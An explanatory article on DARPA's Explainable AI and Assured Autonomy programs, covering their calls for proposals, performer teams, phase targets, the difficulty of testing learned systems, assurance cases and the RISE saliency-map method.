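# DARPA's Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy programs: early US government funding for safe machine learning

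## What is DARPA, and why did it see machine learning as unreliable in 2016?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is an agency of the United States Department of Defense that pays universities, companies and laboratories to research technology the military may want later. Two of its programs, Explainable AI (XAI) and Assured Autonomy, were early examples of US government funding for the safety of machine learning, the branch of computing in which a program's behavior comes from data instead of hand-written rules. In August 2016, DARPA briefed possible bidders on XAI, which was about building systems that can explain their decisions to the people who use them. In August 2017, it announced Assured Autonomy, which was about how to show that vehicles with machine-learned components are safe. Around the same time, a few philanthropists were funding research on the dangers of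 much more advanced AI.

DARPA saw two problems with machine learning. People who used a learned system could not tell why it had reached a decision, so they could not judge when to rely on it. The Explainable AI (XAI) program set out to address this. Engineers also had no accepted way to show that a learned system would behave safely in untested situations, which became the focus of the Assured Autonomy program.

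### How a DARPA program works

A DARPA program manager conceives a program, selects its teams and runs it for a fixed term. David Gunning managed XAI, and Sandeep Neema managed Assured Autonomy. The manager issues a public call for proposals, known as a Broad Agency Announcement, which describes a problem and leaves most of the method to the bidders. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the slides for the August briefing, Gunning (2016) asked each bidder to propose its own learning technique, way of presenting explanations and first test problem. DARPA calls the groups that win contracts "performers". The call also divides the work into numbered technical areas, so that a group of psychologists, for example, can bid on only the psychology.

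The contracts run in phases. XAI had two phases. In the first, starting in 2017, teams were to demonstrate their systems on problems they had chosen themselves. In the second, due to end in 2021, they had to work on common problems so that teams could be compared. Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, planned three phases of 18, 15 and 15 months. Each phase has milestones, which can be documents or numerical targets. XAI's psychology team had to give DARPA an interim report on theories of explanation after six months, a final report after twelve and a computational model after twenty-four. Neema set a numerical target in his slides, marked as an illustration because bidders had to propose their own exact metrics. He estimated that assuring a system currently took 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials, and aimed to reduce that to a tenth in the first phase, a hundredth in the second and a thousandth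 in the third.

Someone other than the developers should evaluate the work. For XAI, that was the Naval Research Laboratory, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a program update with the same title as the earlier slides. The laboratory's job was to define the common problems and measures with the teams, run the tests, and also test existing machine-learning techniques as a baseline. Assured Autonomy had a looser arrangement. The groups that supplied the test vehicles and set the challenge problems could not hold contracts to develop the safety tools, but they had to help apply those tools to their own vehicles.

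The Defense Department sorts research into numbered budget categories, and Gunning showed bidders three of them. Basic research (6.1) seeks knowledge "without specific applications in mind". Applied research (6.2) looks for ways to meet a specific need. Technology development (6.3) builds hardware and software for field experiments. A mathematical study of why neural networks work would be basic research, while a study of how to explain a drone's choices to the person who sends it on missions is closer to applied research. XAI took its test areas from military jobs like the drone example, but it asked teams to deliver software and reports, not equipment for the field.

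### Why learned systems are hard to explain and hard to guarantee

A neural network performs a long series of arithmetic operations. It receives an image as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights, combines them and passes the results on. During training, the network is shown many examples, and its weights are repeatedly adjusted slightly to reduce its errors. In Gunning's simplified 2017 description, units in the first layer respond to simple shapes, units in later layers to more complex structures, and units in the last layers to abstract concepts. Engineers do not specify what each unit should respond to.

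A classifier is a model that sorts its inputs into categories. In Gunning's example, a classifier takes in a photograph and outputs "cat" with a probability of 0.93. That number indicates some confidence, but it doesn't show the user whether the network relied on the whiskers or on the sofa behind them. His slides' military example is an analyst who searches huge collections of video and images and must decide which of the system's suggestions to pursue and which are false alarms.

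A reinforcement learning system learns without labeled answers. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward actions that bring more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. XAI's other test area was a simulated drone that learns its missions this way, with an operator who reviews its behavior afterwards and decides what to delegate next time. Explanation is arguably harder here, because a single move may make sense only because of a reward many steps later.

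Engineers can print out every weight in a network and trace every multiplication, but a list of millions of multiplications doesn't give an analyst or an operator a reason they can use. Gunning's slides included a chart, since widely copied, that plotted the accuracy of learning techniques against their explainability, with deep neural networks at the accurate end and decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) at the explainable end. The slides label the explainability axis "notional", so the chart shows a believed trade-off rather than a measured one.

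A system's behavior is also hard to guarantee when engineers can't specify it precisely. With ordinary software, an engineer can check the code against a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixels, which is why engineers use learning instead. The evidence that a network recognizes pedestrians is that it did so on a set of examples. That evidence is weaker under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, such as when a network trained on summer streets is used in snow. Some systems also keep learning after delivery. When DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy, Neema pointed out that existing approaches to assurance assume systems which, "once deployed, do not learn and evolve". The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems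 Guidebook* (2025), published after both programs were originally scheduled to end, still lists black-box AI components as a cause of unknown performance in untested scenarios.

### Why testing was not enough

The Pentagon had reached a similar conclusion about autonomous machines in general before either program existed. The Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015), written by a working group on testing, distinguishes automated systems, which carry out predetermined responses to well-defined tasks, from autonomous systems, which can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. Testing all possible states and all ranges of inputs is standard practice and makes some sense for automated systems, but the strategy calls it "an unachievable goal" for autonomous ones.

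The strategy gives several reasons. The number of possible situations grows exponentially as conditions and their interactions multiply, a problem engineers call state-space explosion. The environment is unpredictable, and other actors in it react to the machine, which then reacts to them. Small factors can also combine into behavior that no single part would show, so testing each part separately may miss it. Human operators used to compensate for brittle software and could switch it off, but the strategy predicts that this safeguard will also fail as machines act faster or out of radio contact.

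The working group treated this as a current problem. It cited a 2010 Air Force report, which held that systems with more than relatively low levels of autonomy were kept out of use because there were no suitable methods for checking them. It also repeated a finding that autonomy technology already in the field had skipped the formal test process because of the demands of recent wars.

How much testing would be enough? For cars there is an answer in numbers, from the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization in California. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that demonstrating the reliability of self-driving cars by driving them would take millions of miles and possibly billions. Their simplest calculation goes as follows. Let R be the probability that a car gets through any one mile without a fatal failure. The probability of n such miles in a row is Rⁿ. A long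 clean run would be unlikely for a car worse than R, so a clean run of n miles supports the claim that the car is at least as reliable as R with confidence

C = 1 − Rⁿ, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

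That is the minimum, and it assumes the cars kill no one during the test. If the cars are instead about as dangerous as human drivers, estimating their fatality rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. That would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars take longer to test because they fail less often.

Neema's slides quoted a still larger figure from RAND, 11 billion miles of driving, which would take 500 years and cost $6 billion. The 500 years is consistent with the same hundred-car fleet. The slides don't show how the cost was calculated, but it comes to roughly 55 cents a mile. These figures concern deaths, which are very rare per mile. Road tests are more practical for injuries and ordinary crashes, for which Kalra and Paddock find that a few million miles without failure could be enough. But safety engineers most need to rule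 out rare disasters, and DARPA thought that simulation offered very little confidence about those.

A car that keeps learning makes matters worse, since miles driven before a change are weaker evidence about the car after it.

### Proof, and the assurance case

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system meets its specification for every input in a stated range, rather than testing inputs one at a time. The Department of Defense describes two broad approaches. One turns the question into a theorem and proves it. In the other, called model checking, a computer searches every possible execution of the program for one that breaks the requirements.

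In a brake-by-wire system, the pedal sends an electronic signal and a computer applies the brakes. A specification might require full braking force within a tenth of a second of a full press on the pedal. A tester would press the pedal a thousand times, at different speeds and temperatures, and time the response. Someone doing formal verification would write equations for the sensor, the computer and the brake, and prove that the system meets the limit at every combination of speed and temperature in a stated range. The proof covers vastly more cases than the test, but it applies only to the equations. If the brake wears until the equations no longer describe it, the car can fail to stop in time even though the proof is still valid.

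Engineers therefore combine the two. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim of safety to the evidence for it. The top claim might be that the brakes are safe. It rests on narrower claims that the sensor reads the pedal correctly, the computer sends the right command, and the brake delivers the force. Test records, proofs and inspections support those claims. The working group compares this to a legal case, and traces it to the safety cases that European industries had long used for nuclear plants, transport and avionics. An assurance case lets a regulator see which evidence supports each claim and where evidence is missing, though it does not itself make a system safe. In 2015 the group found that these arguments were still mostly manual, subjective and hard to reuse.

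Neema used the brakes to show bidders where machine learning prevents engineers from assuring safety. His slides state that engineers can provide safety assurance for manual brake-by-wire, where a driver decides when to stop, but not for an automatic collision-avoidance version of the same system. That version adds a camera, a trained neural network to interpret the picture, and a controller that learns how the vehicle responds.

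The assurance case now needs an extra claim, that the car will brake whenever there is an obstacle ahead. Test images support this claim only for scenes that resemble them. A proof would need a specification of "obstacle" in pixels, and none exists. Because the controller adjusts itself, the equations that described the car last month may also be out of date. Everything the engineers knew about the pedal and the brake still holds, but it is no longer enough to support the top claim.

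Even a perfect proof that a brake meets its specification would not show that the specification is right. The Pentagon uses "verification" to mean checking that a system was built correctly, and "validation" to mean checking that it is the right solution to the problem.

### Trust as a condition for use

The Defense Science Board is a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense. In its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), the board urged the Defense Department to adopt autonomous systems faster and named trust as the core issue in doing so. It wanted designers to establish that a machine was trustworthy before it entered service, and operators to be able to tell during use whether it was still working reliably and within its competence.

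Several of the obstacles in its report concern learning. The board warned that the "reasoning" of a deep neural network may differ strikingly from a human decision-maker's. Systems that learn will also change after their initial tests, so those tests will no longer be sufficient. The board wanted machines to keep an understandable record of the reasoning behind their actions, and asked whether such an audit trail would increase trust. Military systems also face intelligent opponents who are trying to make them fail, which most commercial products do not.

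In 2015, the Department of Defense described trust as something in people's minds rather than a trait of the machine. It warned that operators abuse systems they trust too much and don't use systems they trust too little. XAI took a similar view. Its stated aim was "appropriate trust", which means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

The board's report is clearly linked to Assured Autonomy, but the dates do not support the conclusion that it produced XAI. The report is dated June 2016, and C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016) covered its release on August 24, thirteen days after Gunning had briefed XAI's bidders. His slides do not cite the board, the 2015 strategy, or RAND. Neema quoted all three near the start of his Assured Autonomy presentation, and DARPA's announcement of that program named the board's report and drew on it.

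The failures discussed in these documents were of the kind where a vehicle hits something or a weapon hits the wrong thing. The board discussed "high-regret" outcomes and attacks by adversaries, but a commentary from the Federation of American Scientists, *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"*, observed that it had not considered catastrophic failure modes in any depth. In the passage Neema chose for his slide, the board's more immediate fear was that the military would not adopt autonomous systems without trust.

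## What did the two programs ask for, and whom did they fund?

DARPA published the call for XAI on August 10, 2016, and accepted full proposals until November 1. Gunning planned four years of work, starting on May 1, 2017. Work did start that May, according to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), a magazine article that describes each team and its methods. The article is an insiders' account, since Aha led the evaluation of XAI at the Naval Research Laboratory. It covers progress only up to the first formal tests in the fall of 2018.

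### The questions XAI wanted answered

XAI was for end users: people who depend on an AI system's decisions, recommendations or actions in their work. Gunning listed six things that such a person might want to know:

- why the system made a particular decision
- why it rejected the alternatives
- when it tends to get things right
- when it tends to get things wrong
- when it deserves the user's trust
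- how the user can fix its mistakes

One of Gunning's slides shows a system that labels a video clip as two trucks performing a loading activity. An analyst who asks why the system chose that label, and not another, is asking about that one clip. The next three questions are about the system in general. For example, an analyst who knows that it often mistakes parked trucks for loading trucks can discount that kind of alert in future. Correcting an error requires more than an explanation, because the user's correction has to change the model. In the call, Gunning described this ability as "beyond the reach of most current machine learning techniques", and his slides marked it as extra credit.

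AI researchers had worked on explanation since the 1970s. Early AI systems reasoned by logical inference on symbols that people could more or less read, so they could print a trace of their steps. But they were expensive to build and too brittle for real conditions. Machine learning systems were more effective but had no readable trace. Gunning and Aha add that the older work had not satisfied users, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation.

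The call therefore asked each team in technical area 1, Explainable Learners, for both an explainable model and an explanation interface, the part of the system that presents reasons to the user. Technical area 2 covered the psychology of explanation. Gunning expected each team in the first area to combine a machine learning group with a group from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. He wanted users to be able to question an explanation and ask for more detail. His example of existing work was an interface for a very simple model that sorted texts into categories, and he wanted XAI teams to build such interfaces for much more complex systems. Research on dialogue or on modeling users was welcome only if it served explanation.

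### Three strategies for explainable models

The call gave three examples of ways to make a model more explainable. Gunning allowed bidders to combine them or propose something different.

Deep explanation keeps the neural network but changes how engineers build or train it. They might choose the training data, the layers or the measure of error so that the network learns features people can recognize. They might also train a second network to put explanations into words, much as caption generators describe photographs.

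Interpretable models are learning techniques whose results have a structure people can follow. Examples in the call included models of cause and effect, grammars that divide a scene into parts, and Bayesian rule lists, which are short series of if-then rules learned from data. Gunning wanted to fund these techniques even if they performed worse than neural networks.

Model induction treats an existing model as a black box. Researchers vary the inputs, observe the outputs, and fit a simpler model that approximates the original. Gunning's example was a 2016 method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. These techniques could apply to almost any machine learning system, including those already in use.

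To explain why a model labels a photograph "cat", a team pursuing deep explanation might train a network with separate units for fur, whiskers and claws, and report which were active. A team using interpretable models might learn a rule that combines those features. A team using model induction might cover parts of the photograph and see which ones, when hidden, lower the probability of "cat".

An interpretable model is its own explanation, but the other two strategies can produce a plausible explanation that is wrong about how the system reached its decision. A second network could learn to write sensible sentences about cats even when the original network had responded to the sofa. Gunning's call also invited methods that would use story generation to "rationalize" a system's reasoning. None of the measures he listed directly tests whether an explanation accurately describes how the model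 works. The closest is a test in which users predict what the system will do next, since a false explanation should make their predictions worse.

### Test problems, schedule and deliverables

The two problem areas were data analytics and autonomy. According to DARPA's web page for the program, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, each paired a type of machine learning with a military task. Data analytics paired classification with intelligence analysis, and autonomy paired reinforcement learning with autonomous systems.

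In data analytics, Gunning wanted problems that combined video with other data and needed explanations that weren't obvious from the video alone. The analyst had to weed out false alarms and notice when a model had become unreliable because the data had changed. In autonomy, the operator might later use the machine on missions its designers had not planned for. Teams were to explain the decisions that matter for such missions, such as why a drone abandoned its route, and could ignore low-level motor control, such as why it sped up one propeller.

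For their own test problems in Phase 1, which lasted 18 months, teams could use public data sets and existing simulators, including OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. Phase 2, with the common problems, was to last 30 months. The call laid out the following sequence for its tests:

1. The evaluator gives each team training data or a simulator, and describes the tasks that users may have to do.
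2. The team trains an explainable model and connects it to its explanation interface.
3. Users do the tasks with the system's help, seeing its decisions and its explanations.
4. The evaluator measures how accurate the model is and how well the explanations helped users understand and manage it.
5. The evaluator tests existing machine learning techniques with a basic interface, as a baseline.

Experiments with people are slow, so Gunning also wanted quicker tests during development. Teams could run automated checks as often as they liked and collect ratings, perhaps once a month, from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Once a year they would run a more intensive study with people performing complex tasks.

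The first evaluation was due in months 14 to 16, with two more at yearly intervals. Teams had to send DARPA monthly reports, a final technical report, and their software with its source code and documentation. The program was meant to produce a library of machine learning and interface modules that developers could use to build other explainable systems for defense or commercial customers. Gunning encouraged open-source software and wanted the government to have at least the right to use the results for its own purposes. DARPA ruled out grants and paid through contracts and similar agreements.

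### The eleven XAI development teams

Gunning had expected 8 to 12 development teams, and DARPA chose 11. The table follows the 2019 article by Gunning and Aha, who name each team's lead investigators and partners. "Visual questions" are typed questions about a picture or video, such as what a person in it is doing.

| Lead organization and investigators | Partners | Approach | Problem area and first tests |
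|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley (Trevor Darrell) | Boston University, University of Amsterdam, Kitware | Deep networks that produce explanations, some selected using a model of the user's beliefs | Both: driving, the strategy game StarCraft II, visual questions |
| Charles River Analytics (Brian Ruttenberg, Avi Pfeffer) | University of Massachusetts, Brown University | A causal model, built by experimenting on a trained system and presented as a narrative | Both: pedestrian detection, Atari games |
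| University of California, Los Angeles (Song-Chun Zhu) | Oregon State University, Michigan State University | Graphs of a scene's parts, causes and goals, explained through dialogue | Both: networks of video cameras, simulated robots and driving |
| Oregon State University (Alan Fern) | None named | Hand-written programs that leave some choices to neural networks, plus extra networks that explain those choices | Autonomy: a purpose-built strategy game |
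| Palo Alto Research Center, PARC (Mark Stefik) | Carnegie Mellon University, Army Cyber Institute, University of Edinburgh, University of Michigan | A model of human thinking that connects the learned system to terms its users understand | Autonomy: simulated drones |
| Carnegie Mellon University (Zico Kolter) | None named | Reinforcement learning that is easier to understand, and explanations of existing policies | Autonomy: Atari games, simulated driving, service robots |
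| SRI International (Mohamed Amer, Giedrius Burachas) | University of Toronto, University of Guelph, University of California, San Diego | Networks that find and display the evidence for an answer | Analytics: questions about images and films |
| Raytheon BBN Technologies (Bill Ferguson) | Georgia Institute of Technology, MIT, University of Texas at Austin | Labels for individual units in a network, combined with similar cases from the training data | Analytics: visual questions |
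| University of Texas at Dallas (Vibhav Gogate) | UCLA, Texas A&M University, Indian Institute of Technology Delhi | Models that combine logic with probability | Analytics: activities in cooking and laboratory videos |
| Texas A&M University (Xia Hu) | Washington State University | Simple models that imitate deep ones | Analytics: social media, news and images |
| Rutgers University (Patrick Shafto) | None named | A few examples, chosen to teach the user how the model makes inferences | Analytics: images and text |

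Universities led seven of the teams. UCLA, Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon and Texas A&M each led one team and partnered in another.

Some teams fit into one of the three strategies. Gunning and Aha list Berkeley, SRI and Raytheon BBN under deep learning, and Rutgers under model induction. Others mixed strategies. Texas A&M trained simple models to imitate deep networks, which resembles model induction, but it also developed ways of extracting explanations from the deep networks. Oregon State's programmers wrote part of an agent's behavior by hand and used networks for the rest.

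Little of the test material was military. Only PARC listed the kind of drone simulator that Gunning had shown bidders, and PARC's partner, the Army Cyber Institute, was the only military organization on a development team. Games and public data sets were quick to set up and easy for other researchers to use. But success in explaining an Atari game is weaker evidence than success on a military task that a system would help an intelligence analyst.

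### The psychology team and the evaluator

The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) led the psychology team under Robert Hoffman. Its partners were MacroCognition and Michigan Technological University. The team reviewed research on explanation in psychology and the philosophy of science, and collected cases in which people gave or received explanations of complex systems. It also advised the developers on how to test their explanations.

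IHMC's model of explanation gave the program its main measures. In this model, a good explanation improves the user's mental model, or understanding of how the system works, which helps them do the task well and trust the system only when they should. Researchers can evaluate each stage by checking the explanation against criteria for a good one, asking users whether it satisfied them, testing whether they can predict the system's behavior, and measuring how well they do the task. Separating these stages matters because a user may like an explanation and learn nothing from it.

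The call had asked for a computational model, by which Gunning meant software that could predict how effective an explanation would be. The team would check those predictions each year against the developers' results. According to Gunning's slides, the government evaluator would not assess the model. By 2019, the schedule in Gunning and Aha listed a "theoretical model" of explanation, to be refined and tested, and no longer described the final product as computational. Researchers can use such a theory to decide what to measure, but they still have to run the experiment to find out whether an explanation works.

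The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator, but in Phase 1 the developers designed and ran their own experiments on problems they had chosen, using a template that the laboratory wrote with IHMC's help. The template called for four conditions: the team's system with an explanation of every decision, with partial explanations, and with no explanations, plus a conventional system that couldn't explain itself. Comparing the team's system with and without explanations shows their effect, and comparing it with the conventional system shows whether the team gave up accuracy to make its system explainable.

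The plan for Phase 2 also became looser. The evaluator was originally going to set common problems, but Gunning and Aha described problems that the developers and the evaluator would select together. If each team has its own problem, its results may be useful but are hard to compare with another team's.

### What Assured Autonomy asked for

Neema briefed bidders for Assured Autonomy on August 15, 2017, and his call for proposals appeared three days later, with full proposals due on October 19. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (2017) said the program could, for example, allow unmanned aircraft to fly in the same controlled airspace as passenger planes.

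The program's goal was "continual assurance" of vehicles and other cyber-physical systems, machines in which software senses and controls physical processes. By Neema's definition, engineers provisionally assure a system's safety and correct functioning when they design it, then monitor, update and re-evaluate that assurance during operation, as the system and its environment change. He defined learning-enabled components broadly, including networks that recognize objects, policies trained by reinforcement learning, and algorithms that learn how a vehicle responds to its controls.

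Assurance is provisional because much of the evidence about a learned component holds only under certain conditions. Suppose tests show that a car's camera network detects obstacles in daylight with a clean lens. The tests are good evidence for the car's safety only while those conditions hold. A runtime monitor, software that checks the system during operation, could check the light and the lens. If the lens gets dirty, the evidence no longer applies, and the car needs another way to stay safe, such as slowing down. Neema built the program around this idea and divided it into four technical areas.

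Design for assurance, technical area 1, covered tools for building and checking a system before use. Neema wanted proofs of both safety, meaning that something bad never happens, and "liveness", meaning that something good eventually does. A car that never leaves its parking space can satisfy the first requirement but not the second. He also wanted simulations that would provoke unanticipated behavior, and tools that would generate runtime monitors automatically from a design.

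Technical area 2, assurance monitoring and control, covered safety while the system operates. Researchers were to develop learning algorithms that respect safety limits as they learn, monitors that enforce those limits, and other monitors that detect distribution shift.

In technical area 3, dynamic assurance, Neema wanted an assurance case that a computer could re-evaluate during operation. This requires exact rules for how confidence in a claim depends on the evidence for it. Teams in this area would also combine the design teams' evidence into a single argument and advise the other teams on what was missing.

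Technical area 4, integration and experimentation platforms, provided vehicles, simulators and test problems. Everything had to be unclassified so that the other researchers could use it. Neema expected to fund two platforms to show that the tools were not specific to one kind of vehicle, and asked the tool developers to plan for both.

He illustrated the plan with an imaginary autonomous ship. In Phase 1, the ship would learn to recognize other vessels, and its developers would build an assurance case that it followed COLREGS, the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. In Phase 2, it would learn to pursue a vessel that was trying to escape, and the developers would have to show that it still followed the rules. In Phase 3, it would also learn how both vessels move, and the demonstration would switch from simulation to a physical stand-in for the ship. The collision rules are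 a convenient test because they already specify how a ship must behave. Recognizing which rule applies is harder, because it depends on the ship's learned perception.

### The targets for each phase

The cut in physical trials was one of four illustrative targets in Neema's slides, one for each technical area.

| Measure | State in 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system the design tools can handle | 10 or more dimensions, with no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components (low complexity) | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components (medium) | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components (high) |
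| Monitoring overhead | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Conditional evidence in the assurance case | Not applicable | 10 items | 100 items | 1,000 items |
| Physical trials needed for assurance | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1 of the baseline | 0.01 of the baseline | 0.001 of the baseline |

A dimension here is one of the quantities needed to describe the system's state. A car on flat ground has at least four: two for position, one for direction and one for speed. More dimensions make verification much harder. If a tool divides each quantity into ten ranges, 20 dimensions give 10²⁰ combinations, 40 give 10⁴⁰, and 100 give 10¹⁰⁰. Nobody could check those one by one, so going from 20 to 100 dimensions requires methods that rule out enormous numbers of cases at once.

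Monitoring overhead is the extra computing and other resources that monitors use, compared with the system's normal use. A small drone may have little computing power to spare, so a monitor that adds 50% overhead could be impractical even if it works. The most ambitious target was to reduce the number of physical trials from between 10,000 and 100,000 to between 10 and 100 by the end of Phase 3.

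All four measures describe the size of the problem or the effort needed to solve it. They don't count accidents or show whether an assurance case is correct. An argument with 1,000 pieces of evidence can still omit a hazard, and running fewer trials is safe only if proofs and simulations find the failures that the omitted trials would have found. In Neema's plan, the platform demonstrations had to check for these problems.

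### Who worked on Assured Autonomy

Public information about Assured Autonomy's performers is scattered across publications by DARPA and the performers themselves. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) names the teams in three demonstrations from the end of Phase 1. *Assured Learning* describes the software company Galois' work with four universities, and *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)* covers the research institute SRI's share. *The ExACT Tools for Safe Autonomy* announced that the research company HRL Laboratories had joined the program.

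| Performer | Contribution | Test platform |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | VerifAI, a toolkit for designing and analyzing systems with learned components | Boeing: aircraft |
| Collins Aerospace | Software architecture and analysis for high-assurance autonomy | Boeing: aircraft |
| SGT Inc. | Assurance technology, demonstrated with Berkeley and Collins | Boeing: aircraft |
| HRL Laboratories | ExACT, the Expressive Assurance Case Toolkit | Army ground vehicle center: off-road vehicle |
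| Vanderbilt University | ALC, an integrated set of tools for building and checking systems with learned components | Northrop Grumman: underwater vehicle |
| University of Pennsylvania | Learned control and perception, with their assurance | Northrop Grumman: underwater vehicle |
| Galois, with Purdue, UT Austin, Oregon State and Rice | Training, testing, and recovery from failures during operation | None named |
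| SRI | TrinityAI, for trustworthy, resilient and interpretable AI | None named |

HigherGov, a database of government contracts, reproduces the Pentagon's notice of Vanderbilt's award in April 2018, which lists 34 offers. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, published the notice for Rockwell Collins (now Collins Aerospace), which gives the same number, so the figure is probably the total for the whole call. The Air Force Research Laboratory handled both contracts, which ran until April 2022, in line with Neema's four-year schedule.

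The Vanderbilt notice describes the work without mentioning Assured Autonomy, but *Developing and Maintaining the Assurance of Software with Open-Source Components* (Karsai, 2024), a Vanderbilt presentation, gives the same contract number and credits the program. HRL's award was explicitly for Assured Autonomy and lasted longer than the others, running for six years and four months from May 2018, according to HigherGov.

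DARPA ended up with at least three test platforms instead of the two that Neema expected. Boeing provided a simulation and a small test aircraft that had to follow the centerline and avoid obstacles while taxiing. The Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center provided a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle, which had to follow a planned path around obstacles. Northrop Grumman's underwater vehicle had to inspect seafloor infrastructure without a map. These tests were more realistic than most of XAI's first test problems, but they still took place in controlled settings. Neema said after Phase 1 that the technology needed important further work before real deployment.

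As with XAI, the planned product was software for other engineers. Barve (2021) describes a website where users could find the program's tools, run them, and read documentation and examples. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal lists eight entries under formal verification but only one under assurance arguments and assurance cases. This suggests that the program produced more separate tools for proving properties of learned components than for combining the evidence into a safety argument. The counts are a rough guide at best, since one large toolkit can take more work than several small ones, and some integrated toolkits cover several areas.

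### Measuring people and measuring machines

The two programs had different criteria for success. For XAI, an explanation worked if it helped people, so researchers had to run experiments with users. The system didn't have to become more accurate. For example, if an analyst learned from an explanation that the system was unreliable at night and stopped relying on it then, the program had achieved something even though the system made as many mistakes as before.

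Assured Autonomy relied on evidence about the machine: proofs, simulations, test results and readings from monitors. A vehicle could meet its safety requirements even if its operator did not understand its neural networks. This suits a vehicle that has to brake faster than a person can react, but it makes safety depend more on a complete specification. An analyst who sees an odd recommendation may notice a problem that nobody planned for, whereas a runtime monitor can respond only to the kinds of problems its designers built it to detect, even if one of those is as broad as "unfamiliar data".

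Because their goals differed, the two programs organized their work differently. In XAI, each team built a whole system, from the learned model to the interface, and could demonstrate it without the other teams. This made it easy to fund eleven approaches at once, but hard to compare them. In Assured Autonomy, a proof from one team might depend on a monitor from another, and both had to work on a vehicle from a third. Neema therefore expected the teams to join integrated groups and sign agreements to work together. He also set numerical targets, while Gunning specified what to measure but not how much an explanation should improve a user's performance.

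Four institutions took part in both programs: Berkeley, SRI, Oregon State and the University of Texas at Austin. SRI worked on making models' decisions interpretable in both. Its XAI team built explanations for people who ask questions about images and video. For Assured Autonomy, SRI's aim was to make models easier to verify and audit.

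## How do the explanation methods built under the program work?

XAI's teams explained learned systems in different ways. Researchers at Boston University hid parts of a photograph and recorded how a classifier's answer changed. A group at MIT labeled the individual units in a network. Researchers at Oregon State University reduced a game-playing network to a small diagram, and the Rutgers team chose training examples from which a person could predict what a classifier would do.

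### Hiding parts of an image

A saliency map is a picture that marks the parts of an input that most affected a model's output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), a way to make one without access to the inside of the model. All three worked at Boston University, a partner on Berkeley's XAI team, and they credit the program with partial support.

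A researcher hides random parts of the photograph thousands of times and records the classifier's score each time. If the score tends to be high when a pixel is visible, that pixel is important.

Let I be the image and M a random mask, with a 1 for each pixel that stays visible and a 0 for each hidden one. The model's score for the masked image is f(I ⊙ M). The importance of pixel λ is its average score over all masks that leave λ visible:

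S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which fits many such methods into one framework, describes this as the mean prediction when a given pixel is included. Nobody can try every mask, so researchers estimate the average from N random ones, where E[M] is the chance that a mask leaves a pixel visible:

S(λ) ≈ Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ) / (N · E[M])

Suppose an image has four pixels, A, B, C and D. The model gives the image a score of 0.9 when A is visible and 0.1 otherwise. A researcher tries four masks.

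| Visible pixels | Model's score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 |
| A and C | 0.9 |
| B and D | 0.1 |
| C and D | 0.1 |

Both masks that show A score 0.9, so A's importance is 0.9. B appears once with A and once without, which gives (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5. C also gets 0.5. D appears only in masks that hide A, so it gets 0.1.

The map correctly ranks A highest, but it also ranks B and C above D, although none of the three affects the model's output. This is because the sample happened to include no mask showing A and D together. If the researcher adds the two missing pairs, AD and BC, then B, C and D all score about 0.37, while A stays at 0.9. The irrelevant pixels still score above zero because they sometimes share a mask with A, so only the differences between pixels are informative.

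Petsiuk and colleagues could not mask a real photograph one pixel at a time. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 2^50,176 possible masks, and small scattered changes can swing a classifier's score for no good reason. Instead, they drew a 7 by 7 grid, kept each cell with a probability of one half, enlarged the grid smoothly to the size of the image, and shifted it by a random distance. They used 4,000 masks per explanation for the common image classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for another, ResNet50. Each explanation therefore requires running the classifier thousands of times. Some maps are still noisy, for the same reason that D and B got different scores.

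In one test photograph, ResNet50 detected a cow among several sheep. The RISE map for "cow" was centered on a black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep. A user who knows this can guess when the classifier will fail again.

One existing test of whether a map is right, the "pointing game", checks whether the map's highest point falls on the object that a person has outlined. But a classifier might recognize cars partly by the road beneath them, in which case the pointing game would count an accurate map that marks the road as an error. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that don't use human annotations. In the deletion test, they removed pixels from the image in order of importance and measured how fast the model's probability fell. In the insertion test, they started from a blurred image, restored the most important pixels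 first, and measured how fast the probability rose. The score for each test is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels changed.

| Method (explaining ResNet50) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME, the 2016 method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin | 0.122 | 0.694 |
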